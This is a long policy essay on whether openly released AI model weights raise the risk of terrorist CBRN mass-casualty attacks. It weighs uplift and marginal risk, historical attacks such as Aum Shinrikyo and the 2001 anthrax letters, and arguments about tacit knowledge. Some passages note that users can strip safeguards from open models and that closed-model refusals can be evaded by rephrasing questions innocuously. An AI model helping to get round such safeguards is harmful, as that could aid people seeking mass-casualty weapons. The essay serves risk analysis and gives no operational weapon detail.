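# Does open release of powerful AI models increase the risk of terrorist or mass-casualty attacks?

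## What is an open release, and how could it add to the risk of mass killing?

In an open release, a developer publishes an AI model's weights, the numbers that hold what the model learned in training. Anyone can then download the model, run it on their own machines and alter it. Companies in China, the United States and France now publish the weights of models that come close to the strongest commercial ones on some tests. The fear is that such a model might help a terrorist group or a lone attacker carry out a mass-casualty attack, meaning one that kills or injures about a hundred people or more. Most of the debate concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, especially biological ones.

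### What the developer gives up

A language model is essentially a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model predicts text well. Training takes an enormous amount of computing, but the finished weights can be copied as easily as any other large file.

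With a closed model, the weights stay on servers run by the developer or a host it licenses. Users send questions and receive answers, but never receive the weights. The developer can therefore apply safeguards such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering inputs and outputs, and shutting down accounts that look dangerous. With an open-weight model, users have the weights. The developer can still train the model to refuse requests before publishing it, but can't see what people do with it afterwards. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that users can also remove the model's safeguards.

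People often call these models "open source", which overstates how open they are. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the training data information that the standard definition of open source AI requires. So an outsider can run and change the model but usually can't check what it was trained on, including whether that data contained dangerous material.

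The largest open models need racks of expensive chips, so not everyone can run them on their own hardware. On a general index of ability, Mozilla puts the best model that fits on a single server ten points below the top, and the best that fits on one graphics chip 23 points below. But a user with no hardware can rent some, or pay one of the many companies that host open models.

An open release is permanent, because a developer can take its files down from Hugging Face, the site where most open models appear, but can't delete the copies on other people's machines. Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button", and supporters of open release agree. In July 2026 Amazon, Mistral, Meta, OpenAI and many other companies signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter defending open weights. The signatories concede that developers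 can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. According to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), people have downloaded Chinese open-weight language models more than ten billion times.

A licence can forbid some uses, but it only restrains people who fear a lawsuit. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Meta, whose open models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence explicitly prohibited this.

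Underestimating a model's danger is therefore harder to correct after an open release. The developer of a closed model can tighten a filter or withdraw the model on the day someone notices the problem. A developer that publishes weights has to judge the danger correctly before release, including the danger from whatever users learn to get out of the model in later years.

### Who publishes strong models, and why

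The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 come mostly from China. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, published Kimi K3 in July. In October, it introduced an improved version in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* and promised to release the weights by 4 November. They were on Hugging Face by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Moonshot's Chinese rivals include DeepSeek, with V4.1-Flash, and Z.ai, with GLM-5.3. These models are widely used. Mozilla found that eight of the ten most used models in August on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, had open weights, and that Chinese companies had built seven of the eight.

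Western developers have been trying to catch up. Reflection AI, an American start-up, released its first open model, Beam, on 16 October, one day after Meta released a larger one (Marshall 2026, *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*). The French company Mistral opened the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 at the end of October, and Amazon followed with Ergo on 1 December. OpenAI and Google also publish some open-weight models but keep their most capable systems closed.

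In a comparison that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, how well open models performed against closed ones depended heavily on the task. The open model Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every closed model in the table on DeepSWE, a public coding test. On a public test of scientific computing work, it scored 36, against 70 for the best closed model. Mozilla cites an average lag of about four months between closed and open models. None of these figures measures help with weapons, but they do show that open models are no longer necessarily weak.

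Companies give away something so expensive largely for commercial reasons. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, explained Moonshot's reasons to Krywko. American export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and demand for K3 was so high that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling it. Once the weights are public, other companies can run the model on their own chips, which spreads it much further than Moonshot could alone, and Moonshot can still sell subscriptions. Chan thinks the chip shortage makes open release more attractive to Chinese developers in general, though it doesn't fully explain the choice.

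Amazon rents out computers, so it can give a model away and still earn money from running it. One Amazon executive has also described a "gap" in the market for a capable open model from a trusted American organisation (Fried, 2026, *Amazon is entering the AI price wars*). Mistral sells what it calls sovereign AI, which customers can host themselves, and pitches it to businesses that worry about losing access to closed models (Nolan, 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

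Reflection AI is more mission-driven. Its *Building Frontier Open Intelligence* warns that a few closed laboratories could end up controlling the technology that everything else runs on. The company was also responding to a rival. 褚 (2026), in *海外开源模型重新提速*, a Chinese-language article on the new Western models, recounts that the founders had planned to build on others' open models but changed course when DeepSeek pulled ahead and no Western equivalent appeared.

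Governments have their own motives for supporting open release. China's president, Xi Jinping, has called for "open source, collaboration and sharing" in AI, and the state news agency Xinhua presents open weights as affordable AI for poorer countries. The signatories of the American letter see open weights as a way for the United States to lead.

Because companies have so many different motives, one company's restraint has limited effect. Özcan and colleagues observe that when one company considers a model too dangerous to publish, another can release a comparable one after hardly any evaluation. This matters because the risk of any single release depends on what else people can already get.

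### Added to what?

*Uplift* is how much better a person does at a task with an AI model than with a stated alternative, usually the internet alone. This alternative is called the *baseline*. *Marginal risk* is the extra risk a release creates, given what people can already do with existing tools, including models already available.

Knitting will do as an example. A hundred people who have never held a needle get a month to make a wearable jumper. With the help of a new open-weight model, 58 of them manage it. How much did the model help? (The figures are imaginary.)

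| What the beginners would have had otherwise | How many of 100 succeed with it | Uplift from the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Wool and needles only | 2 | +56 |
| The internet | 40 | +18 |
| The internet and an earlier open-weight model | 52 | +6 |
| The internet and a closed model | 60 | −2 |

Every row is correct, so a critic could truthfully say that the model makes beginners 29 times as likely to succeed, and the developer could reply that beginners would have done slightly better with a product already on sale.

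The top row is useless for most real decisions, since practically everyone who might plan an attack has the internet. The bottom row is harder to judge, because a closed model belongs in the baseline only if it will help with the task. If the closed service refuses to discuss knitting and users can't get around the refusals, they have only the internet, about 40 of them succeed, and the uplift from the new open model is 18 again. So a developer who defends an open release by saying that closed models can already do the same thing is assuming that the safeguards on those closed models don't work very well.

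Earlier open models belong in the baseline because nobody can take them back. But if three open releases in a row raised the number of successful knitters from 40 to 46, then to 52, then to 58, each developer could truthfully say its own model added only six, even though together they added 18. A company deciding about one model may reasonably consider the six, but a government deciding whether to allow open release at all should consider the total of 18 and the trend.

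### Knowledge, help and deaths

People who argue about AI and weapons often fail to distinguish three claims: that a model contains dangerous knowledge, that it helps a person do more, and that more people die as a result.

Checking a model's knowledge is fairly easy. Researchers give it exam questions and mark the answers, without needing human participants.

A capable model may still not help a novice (here, someone without training in the relevant science), who may not know what to ask or may fail to notice that an answer is wrong. A lot of practical work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down, so users can make mistakes even with accurate instructions. To measure how much a model helps, researchers give some participants the model and others only the baseline, then compare how they do. In a written-task study, they score answers or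 plans on paper. In a wet-lab study, participants do physical laboratory work with harmless stand-ins, which is slower and more expensive but much closer to what an attacker would have to do. A gain on paper may or may not carry over to the laboratory.

For more people to die, someone also has to want to kill, make the attempt, avoid arrest and succeed. A simple product keeps track of this:

expected deaths per year = N × p × D

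Expected deaths per year are N × p × D, where N is the number of attempts in a year, p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and D is the average number of deaths when one does. The marginal risk of a release is the difference between this product with the release and without it. Knowledge affects the risk only by changing N, p or D. If most attempts fail for lack of money, materials or nerve, a better source of information may hardly change p. But N may rise if people come to believe that AI has made such an attack feasible, even if they are wrong.

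### The two sides

One side holds that open release adds little danger. Dangerous knowledge was available in libraries, in journals and on the internet long before language models were trained on it. Past attackers were often not very capable, and on this view they failed for reasons that a better explanation would not have fixed. Closed models don't guarantee protection either. The signatories of the July letter, who are concerned with cyberattacks rather than weapons, argue that outsiders can break into closed systems or misuse them, that defenders need models as good as the attackers' models, and that people find flaws sooner when many of them can examine a model. Reflection AI likewise rejects "security through obscurity" in favour of open research. If all this is right, restricting open models would give up large benefits to prevent very little harm.

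The other side thinks the past is a poor guide because past attackers had no capable AI to help them, and the pool of people willing to attack may be changing. Özcan and colleagues accept that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warn against taking this as evidence of safety, since the world may learn that a model crossed a dangerous threshold only after it has been released and misused. In *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Lopez Conte (2026) describes the risks from malicious non-state groups as growing faster than the policy response. Another worry is willful ignorance, in which a developer chooses not to test its model for dangerous abilities and can then truthfully say it knows of none.

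### Why biology dominates the debate

A bomb kills people who are near it. A poison kills those it reaches, and an attacker who wants to kill more people needs more poison. Radioactive material contaminates the place where someone scatters it. A nuclear weapon can destroy a city, but it needs material that only states have so far produced, and no language model can supply that. A contagious disease is different because the victims pass it on. The number of deaths then no longer depends on how many attackers there were or how much they made, so this is the case in which a small group might kill very many people. Covid-19, whatever its origin, killed millions. (Some biological agents do not spread from person to person, and in this respect they are more like poisons.)

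The number of people a successful attack kills greatly affects the product above. With one attempt every ten years (N = 0.1), a release that raises the chance of success from 1% to 2% adds an average of 0.05 deaths a year if a successful attack kills 50 people. If a successful attack kills a million people, the same release adds an average of 1,000 deaths a year, though in most years nobody dies.

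That comparison favours the worried side, because causing an epidemic is presumably far harder than setting off a bomb, and a model might barely change the odds. Still, the increase in p would have to be 20,000 times smaller for an epidemic than for a bomb to make the two averages equal. A sceptic can answer that it may well be that small, or zero. No terrorist has ever caused a pandemic, so neither side can take p or D directly from the historical record. Both must rely on less direct evidence, such as what past attackers attempted, what stopped them, and how much better untrained people do when researchers give them a model.

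## How capable were past attackers, and how many people did they kill?

Terrorists have killed relatively few people with CBRN weapons. In *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons*, Tin, Cheng and colleagues (2023) used a University of Maryland database to count 565 events worldwide from 1990 to 2020, with 980 deaths and 7,649 injuries. Chemicals caused nearly all the deaths. The 123 biological events killed 19 people, and the radiological and nuclear events killed nobody.

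That works out at fewer than two deaths per event, but the average is a little misleading because the database includes threats and failed plans that killed no one. Other counts differ greatly from this one. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* gives only 44 deaths from chemical terrorism over a longer period, compared with 965 in the Maryland data. But the paper counts only seven deaths in the 1995 Tokyo subway attack, about half the official figure, so the higher total is probably closer to the truth. Even so, 980 deaths in 31 years is about a third of the number killed on 11 September 2001.

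Most of the argument about AI and terrorism draws on a handful of these cases, plus one from before 1990.

### The attacks and the people behind them

In 1984, members of the Rajneeshee religious movement, which had built a commune in Oregon, contaminated food in local restaurants. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* reports that 751 people fell ill, 45 of them were hospitalized, and nobody died. A small group within the commune carried out the attack within a few weeks, apparently without spending much. The number of people who fell ill makes this a mass-casualty attack, but the group wanted to incapacitate people for a short time, not to kill them. The absence of deaths is therefore poor evidence that terrorists can't kill with disease.

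Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, was trying to kill many people and had extensive resources. At its peak it had more than 10,000 followers in Japan and 30,000 in Russia and elsewhere, according to ABC News' *30 years after deadly Tokyo subway gassing*. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, surrounded himself with doctors, lawyers and scientists from Japan's best universities. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, reports one cult leader's estimate that the organisation was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995. Peter Bergen, a writer on terrorism, gives a more cautious figure of hundreds of millions of dollars in a 2026 article for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center. Either way, Aum had plenty of money. It also had years to work, since its first laboratory for biological weapons was in place by 1990.

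Over the next five years the cult attempted several biological attacks, none of which is known to have hurt anyone. Olson acknowledges that doctors may have missed some cases or attributed them to other causes.

In June 1994 the cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto, killing eight people and injuring 140. On 20 March 1995 it attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, gives 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured, and Bergen gives the same death toll. A fourteenth victim died in 2020 after years of severe after-effects. ABC News reports that Aum killed 27 people in all, including a lawyer who had opposed the cult, his wife and their baby son.

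Danzig, Sageman and Leighton (2011), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, a study for the Center for a New American Security, tried to explain why so much money and talent produced so few deaths, partly by interviewing imprisoned members. In a summary reproduced by Wittes (2011) in *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo*, they judged the biological programme a failure and the chemical programme more capable than the subway attack suggested. Much of the trouble came from how the cult ran itself. A few leaders did the key work, which kept it secret but cut them off from people whose skills they needed. The hierarchy could start a programme and pay for it quickly, but it also gave power and money to people with poor judgement about weapons.

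Inexperience made this worse. Olson writes that most of Aum's recruited scientists and engineers were young, that the cult had little success attracting biologists, and that it tried and failed to hire Russian weapons engineers. The subway attack was also rushed, because Aum had learned that the police were about to raid its buildings and wanted to strike first.

The police had not pressed the cult very hard before then. In a newspaper column that Wittes quotes, David Ignatius writes that they had evidence the cult was making chemical weapons but couldn't prosecute, because no Japanese law specifically banned making poison gas. Yet Danzig and colleagues found that even occasional police action, or the expectation of it, greatly disrupted the cult's weapons work. A competent investigation might have stopped it.

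The anthrax letters of 2001 came from a very different sort of attacker, if the official account is right. They killed five people in the United States and made 17 ill. The FBI was preparing charges against Bruce Ivins, a government researcher, when he died in 2008. The Justice Department later closed the case, concluding that Ivins had acted alone, but no court ever tested this. The National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings* (2011) reports an expert committee's conclusion that the scientific evidence could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee found the evidence consistent with the FBI's conclusion but less definitive than investigators had stated.

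The deadliest biological attack on record was probably carried out by one man who already had the training and worked in a laboratory his employer had paid for, so he did not need a cult or a fortune. The attack killed five people, but nobody knows how many he meant to kill, so the death toll is a poor guide to what a determined expert could do.

Al-Qaeda talked about chemical and nuclear weapons far more than it used them. Before September 2001, Osama bin Laden met a Pakistani nuclear scientist, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, and claimed to have the material for a bomb. The journalist Peter Bergen thinks the claim was almost certainly false. The group's Iraqi branch carried out a series of chlorine bombings between late 2006 and mid-2007. Charles Faddis, who led the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Bergen that the explosions were killing people but the chlorine was not. American forces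 killed or captured many of those responsible.

Islamic State grew out of that Iraqi branch and had the resources of a small country, with some 30,000 fighters and, at its height, a taxable population larger than New York City's. It used crude chemical weapons dozens of times and ran a more ambitious programme from 2015 to 2017. Bergen concludes that it still could not create an effective chemical weapons programme.

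The people who tried to make the poison ricin, usually alone or in small cells, are at the other end of the scale. Bergen lists a militant in Britain in 2003, an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018, and a doctor whom Indian police arrested in Gujarat in 2025. None of them used it.

### Why attackers prefer simple weapons

The death tolls look even smaller next to those of ordinary attacks. The figures below for guns, vehicles, bombs and aircraft come from Bergen and from an earlier study, Bergen and Pandey (2006), in *The Madrassa Scapegoat*.

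| Attack | Means | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Oregon restaurants, 1984 | Biological | 0 |
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | Biological | 5 |
| Matsumoto, 1994 | Chemical | 8 |
| Tokyo subway, 1995 | Chemical | 13 |
| New Orleans, 2025 | Truck | 14 |
| Orlando nightclub, 2016 | Guns | 49 |
| Bali nightclubs, 2002 | Bombs | More than 200 |
| US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, 1998 | Bombs | 224 |
| United States, 11 September 2001 | Hijacked aircraft | Nearly 3,000 |

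The Orlando gunman, Omar Mateen, had no training from any terrorist group. He killed about ten times as many people as Ivins, whom Bergen describes as one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States. He also killed more than twice as many as all the biological events in the Maryland database combined.

Bergen cites the scholars Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin, who observe that terrorists typically favour technology that is accessible and reliable. In countries where guns are easy to buy, an attacker can get one without special knowledge and be fairly sure it will work. Almost anyone can get a vehicle. An unusual weapon takes longer to prepare and may fail, and the longer preparation gives police more time to discover the plot.

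Suppose, hypothetically, that a simple attack works nine times in ten and kills 20 people when it does, for an average of 18 deaths per attempt. A weapon that works one time in a hundred would have to kill 1,800 people when it worked to match that average, and more to make up for the added risk of arrest. An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible and judges the odds realistically will usually choose the simple attack.

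This makes the low death tolls harder to interpret, because most terrorists never tried an unusual weapon and the record doesn't show how well they would have done with one. It also means that a model that makes such a weapon slightly more reliable might not persuade anyone to use it. In the example, if the odds of success rose from one in a hundred to two in a hundred, a successful attack would still have to kill 900 people for the unusual weapon to match the usual one on average.

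Simple attacks have a smaller lead over chemical attacks when the injured are counted as well as the dead. *Terrorism-Related Attacks in East Asia from 1970 through 2020* found that attackers in the region had used explosives eighteen times as often as chemicals, yet chemical attacks produced the three highest casualty totals. Nearly all the victims in Tokyo survived, but injuring many people may be enough for an attacker who mainly wants to cause panic.

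A few attackers want more destruction than a gun or a truck can cause. Asahara hoped to hasten Armageddon, according to ABC News. Someone with that ambition would prefer a small chance of a catastrophe to 20 likely deaths. Such people have been very rare, but that doesn't guarantee they will stay rare.

### Were they "not especially capable"?

It is wrong to say that past terrorists in general were not especially capable, as people who think AI adds little danger sometimes do.

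Bergen and Pandey studied the 79 people responsible for five major attacks on Western targets, from the 1993 World Trade Center bombing to the London bombings of July 2005. They found that 54% had attended university, compared with 52% of Americans. The true share may be higher, because the researchers couldn't determine the education of about a fifth of the group. All the masterminds had degrees. Of those who went to university, 58% earned scientific or technical degrees, and engineering was the most common subject.

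The sample is biased, though. It covers some of the worst attacks in recent memory and leaves out two others, on the USS Cole and on trains in Madrid, because too little was known about the attackers' education. All 79 people in it took part in attacks that worked, and plotters who failed may well have been less educated.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta and the political scientist Steffen Hertog assembled a larger sample for their book *Engineers of Jihad*. Bergen reports that it covered 335 people, from jihadists to right-wing and left-wing extremists, and that engineering was by far the most popular subject among those who had been to university. According to the Maclean's article *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?*, Gambetta and Hertog found credible information on the education of more than 200 men in one of the book's lists of militants, and 45% of these men were engineers.

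But an engineering degree doesn't teach anyone to make or use a biological weapon, and it may not be the reason a group wants someone. Engineers may join because of whom they know or because of their politics. The degree holders in Bergen and Pandey's sample had studied many different subjects. Muhammad Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, had studied urban planning, and one of the London bombers had studied sports science.

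Even an attacker with a relevant degree can kill far fewer people than he intends. Ramzi Yousef, who led the 1993 attack on the World Trade Center, had an engineering degree from a college in Wales, which Bergen and Pandey think helped him. He hoped to kill tens of thousands of people but killed six, even though he used a bomb, a weapon terrorists understand well. Aum's scientists, by contrast, had moved into fields where they had little experience, and their inexperience was evident in their work.

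Very few attackers were competent with unusual weapons. Aum Shinrikyo became competent with chemical weapons to some extent, and the anthrax mailer presumably was competent with anthrax from the start. Many of the others were educated, well organised and deadly, but they used more common weapons.

If earlier plots failed because the plotters didn't know what they were doing, a good adviser might have fixed at least part of the problem, and the history becomes an argument against open release. The sceptic's case is much stronger if plotters failed despite being clever, rich and determined, because the obstacles were then probably ones that advice can't easily remove. The history of Aum, which had many scientists, is therefore more useful to defenders of open models than the history of the ricin amateurs, provided that Aum's failures really were of a kind that advice couldn't fix.

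### How much can so few cases show?

The record can't rule out very much. None of the 123 biological events in the Maryland database caused a hundred casualties (all of them together caused 78). Suppose, generously, that every one was a serious and independent attempt, each with the same chance *p* of causing mass casualties. The probability of seeing no success at all is then

(1 − *p*)^123

and this stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 2.4%. In other words, an unbroken run of failures would not be surprising even if one attempt in fifty were going to succeed.

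The true number of serious attempts is certainly much smaller, since the database includes plans and threats. With a dozen serious attempts, the same calculation allows a *p* of up to 22%. The actual chance could be far lower, but the historical record alone can't show that it is as low as one in a million. Anyone who believes that has to argue from the difficulty of the task. For a weapon that might kill a million people, most of the argument depends on whether the chance is closer to one in fifty or one in a million.

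The recorded cases are also unrepresentative. Tin and colleagues warn that the database relies on public sources, so it may miss events in countries with a weak press or a secretive government. Failed plots are the easiest to miss, because a government may keep quiet about a plot it has stopped, and a plotter who gives up early leaves nothing to report. Researchers also disagree about which incidents to include. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a 2015 assessment that lists just 42 incidents of bioterrorism between 1972 and 2014, only one of which killed anyone.

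Failed attempts missing from the record could support either side. Including them would lower the success rate, which supports the sceptics. But it would also mean that more people have wanted to carry out such attacks than anyone has counted, and more of them might succeed if attacks ever became easier.

Aum is the best-documented case, but Danzig and colleagues, who had access to the perpetrators years afterwards, still described their account of it as burdened with gaps and uncertainties. They thought that assessing Aum while it was still active would have been much harder, and that even correct information would probably have misled whoever had it.

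The most serious gap concerns AI, because the Maryland data end in 2020, before capable chatbots existed. None of the attackers described above is known to have had an expert adviser available at all hours. Aum came closest, and people interpret its history in two ways.

On the first reading, Aum shows that resources and scientists aren't enough. Bergen draws this lesson about the period before AI, though he thinks AI and synthetic biology may now change that. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Apathy and hyperbole cloud the real risks of AI bioweapons* argues more broadly that if biological weapons were simple to develop, more states and terrorist groups would have got the results they wanted from them. If a billion-dollar cult with its own laboratories couldn't cause an epidemic, one person with a laptop seems unlikely to, partly because he may well lack the necessary tacit knowledge.

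The second reading is based on Aum's persistence. After years of accidents and failures, its members carried out two attacks that killed people. Danzig and colleagues concluded that a terrorist group's early failures may be "less a source of comfort than a warning". On this view, Aum mainly lacked experienced people, and better advice might have prevented some of its mistakes.

Secrecy is the strongest argument for the second reading. Aum's leaders had to choose between secrecy and recruiting people who knew more than they did, since any new expert might talk. An open-weight model running on the group's own computers would ease that choice, because the group could ask it questions without involving another person who might go to the police, and no company would see the questions.

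Advice would have helped less with the cult's other weaknesses. It wouldn't have kept the police away, and it would have been useful only if the leaders had listened. They had put the wrong people in charge of the weapons programmes, and they persuaded, isolated or killed members who disagreed.

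## Is missing knowledge what holds attackers back?

People who see little danger in open models think most would-be attackers, like Aum Shinrikyo, lacked something other than information. The anonymous blogger 1a3orn argued this in *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay that a number of AI researchers shared. 1a3orn checked every citation about biological risk in a policy paper on the dangers of open release, and thought none of them was good evidence for the paper's conclusion. The essay sets out two tests that better evidence would have to pass.

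### Substitutes and blockers

Under the *substitution* test, a model adds danger only if it provides information that people can't easily get elsewhere. Stopping a model from explaining gunpowder would achieve nothing, because encyclopedias explain it too. Under the *blocker* test, the lack of that information must also be a large part of what stops people from making a weapon. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is getting refined uranium, so controlling uranium makes more sense than censoring physics textbooks. 1a3orn argues that if something other than knowledge accounts for 99.9% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a language model can remove only the other 0.1%.

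Much of the evidence cited in 2023 could not show whether chatbots gave people anything they couldn't have found with a search engine. A surprising amount of it traced back to one exercise in which students without scientific training got alarming answers from chatbots, with no comparison group using a search engine. A follow-up study had the same gap, and one of its authors conceded in a comment on an essay that a search-engine group would have made the work much more rigorous.

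But a lot depends on what counts as "easily". Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research organisation GovAI, used past plots and a survey of experts and forecasters to estimate how long would-be attackers keep at a project. Of those who put in one month, perhaps a third would put in three months, and only 8% a whole year. On these figures, a tool that cut a year's work to three months would leave four times as many people still going at the end, even if every fact in it was already in a library. (The figures also set a high bar for the tool. As Righetti points out, it would have to help people who are likely to give up within a few months, since most novices are like that.)

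The follow-up study argued that language models make information quicker to find and simpler to understand. 1a3orn responded by rewriting the passage with Google search in place of language models. The new version reads just as well, but hardly anyone would take it as a reason to outlaw search engines. That is a fair point about bans, but it doesn't show that convenience adds no risk. We may have decided, probably correctly, that search engines are worth the risk.

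### A chain of conditions

The 99.9% figure is also based on the assumption that the difficulties of an attack add up. When several steps must all succeed, their chances multiply instead, and the effect of better information is harder to guess.

Suppose an attempt at some task succeeds only if five independent conditions all hold, and each has a 1 in 10 chance. The chance of success is then 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. These numbers are invented.

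| What changes | Chance that an attempt succeeds | Attempts a year | Average wait for a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 100,000 years |
| One condition becomes twice as likely | 1 in 50,000 | 1 | 50,000 years |
| Three conditions become twice as likely | 1 in 12,500 | 1 | 12,500 years |
| All five become twice as likely | 1 in 3,125 | 1 | 3,125 years |
| All five become twice as likely, and ten times as many people try | 1 in 3,125 | 10 | About 313 years |

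Sceptics tend to have the second row in mind, where a tool doubles one condition and so doubles the danger, which remains close to zero because it started there. In the bottom row, the danger grows 320 times even though no single condition more than doubles.

The sceptic's case is even stronger if one condition is close to impossible. If four of the conditions each have an even chance of being met and the fifth has a one-in-a-million chance, the attempt has a 1 in 16 million chance of success. A tool that made the first four certain would raise that chance only to one in a million.

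If an attacker knows enough with probability *k*, perfect information can multiply the overall chance of a successful attack by at most 1/*k*. That is an 11% increase if *k* is 0.9 and a hundredfold increase if *k* is 0.01. Whether missing knowledge is what holds attackers back therefore depends on how small *k* is. The rarity of successful attacks doesn't show that *k* is small, because any of the other conditions for success could be responsible.

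Abi Olvera interviewed biosecurity professionals with decades of laboratory experience for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, and came away more reassured than the headlines had led her to expect. But in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, she accepts that AI can help with understanding research and with planning, coordination and other work outside biology. One tool might therefore help an attacker in several ways at once, which a microbiology textbook doesn't do.

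Real conditions are seldom independent, either. A person with the right training is more likely to have equipment and skilled colleagues. If the five conditions always held together or not at all, the chance of success would be 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100,000. Attackers can also try again. If each attempt has a 1 in 10 chance of success, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one success. An adviser that only helped a group notice its failures sooner could therefore improve its odds.

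### What written instructions leave out

The best evidence that a lack of written knowledge hardly holds attackers back comes from Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a researcher at George Mason University. She interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes and concluded that both programmes depended heavily on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice rather than from documents.

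The clearest case in Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is a Soviet factory at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, which had orders to produce an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute had designed. By her account, the staff received extensive written protocols and samples, but production still took five years. The gaps in their knowledge closed only when scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Adapting the process to the new site took three years of experiments, and the resulting weapon differed from the original. The staff were professionals with state backing and all the documents, so a lack of documents can't have caused the delay.

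Some of the missing knowledge belongs to individuals, who may not realise that one of their habits is essential to an experiment. Some is spread across a team, so no single member has all of it, and it tends to disappear when the team breaks up. Some also lies in how an organisation arranges its work, and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks covert programmes do badly at this because the need to hide gets in the way of learning.

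In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley gives the example of biologists who say their cells look happy. An experienced person can see it but can't explain what to look for. She also describes a Soviet centre whose first staff included leading virologists. They needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with people from an established programme to train them. American veterans told her that their programme started from nothing and that it took about two decades before they felt they knew enough.

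Many experts call such weapons easy to make, perhaps because they haven't thought through every step. A former Soviet weapons scientist first told Ben Ouagrham-Gormley that terrorists could of course do it. She asked him to go through the whole process, and at each stage he thought of something else they would need to know, until he decided that it wasn't so simple. American weapons veterans changed their minds in the same way. These interviews suggest that missing knowledge is an obstacle, although someone asked to list obstacles will probably find some.

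This history may not fully apply to terrorists with AI. State programmes wanted weapons that met military requirements, and an attacker might settle for much less. Righetti also records the objection that many claims about tacit knowledge rest on cases from the 1980s and 1990s, and that laboratory work has since become simpler and easier to learn. The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own speciality, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources and courses.

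### An adviser that answers back

The factory at Stepnogorsk can also support the view that language models could help attackers. Visiting experts solved problems there that documents hadn't, partly because the staff could ask them questions. If a language model is more like those experts than like the documents, past failures with manuals are weak evidence about what it can do.

The author who defended the follow-up study in the comments under *Propaganda or Science* took this view and described language models as "basically cheap domain experts". As a beginner in a biology laboratory, this person had rarely needed to ask how to hold an instrument, and had usually asked a senior student how to check whether something had worked. A model could now answer many of those questions. Richard Moulange, a specialist in AI and biosecurity, described a relevant test to Wiblin, who interviews researchers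 for the podcast *80,000 Hours*. A model receives an account of a failed experiment, often with a photograph, and has to answer questions about it. This test comes much closer to measuring the help that sceptics thought only a colleague could give.

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that AI advice can make up for a novice's lack of experience. She argues that novices can't tell good advice from bad, and cites recent experiments in which AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice contained critical errors that a non-expert would have missed. Even perfect advice doesn't give anyone practical skill, and someone must still test it in a laboratory. She expects AI to be more useful to experts, who can judge what it tells them.

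Her point about errors has weakened as models have made fewer of them, and it will weaken further as they improve. But her point about practice doesn't depend on how good the model is. A model can look at a photograph of a failed experiment, but the visitors to Stepnogorsk could stand next to someone for months and notice mistakes that neither would have thought to describe. Only wet-lab studies can measure how much this matters for a given task.

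1a3orn gave a different reply, aimed specifically at the case against open models. Most questions a beginner would ask in a laboratory are innocent in themselves, so a closed model will answer them too. Anyone who can't rephrase a suspicious question to sound innocent is unlikely to build a biological weapon even with help. If so, banning open models would remove very little of the tutoring an attacker could get from AI. But this assumes that a closed service can't recognise a bad purpose from a long series of innocent-looking questions.

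The study's defender also asked whether sceptics would bet that language models will have roughly no effect on drug development or biological research within three to ten years and, if not, why weapons should be an exception. Few people would take that bet today. Another commenter replied that paper and electric light are also useful to anyone making a weapon, and nobody wants to ban them. On this view, a technology is a special worry only if it helps with weapons more than it helps with everything else. A third commenter preferred to compare how much a technology helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. That seems the better comparison, because a tool could speed up all of biology equally and still favour whichever side needs less time.

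### The bomb manuals of the 1990s

People have argued before about whether to restrict dangerous information that anyone can copy. Within hours of the Oklahoma City bombing in April 1995, someone posted instructions for a similar bomb on the internet. Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed making it a crime to distribute such instructions if the distributor intended or knew that someone would use them for a crime. The Senate approved the measure, but House and Senate negotiators replaced it with a request for a study.

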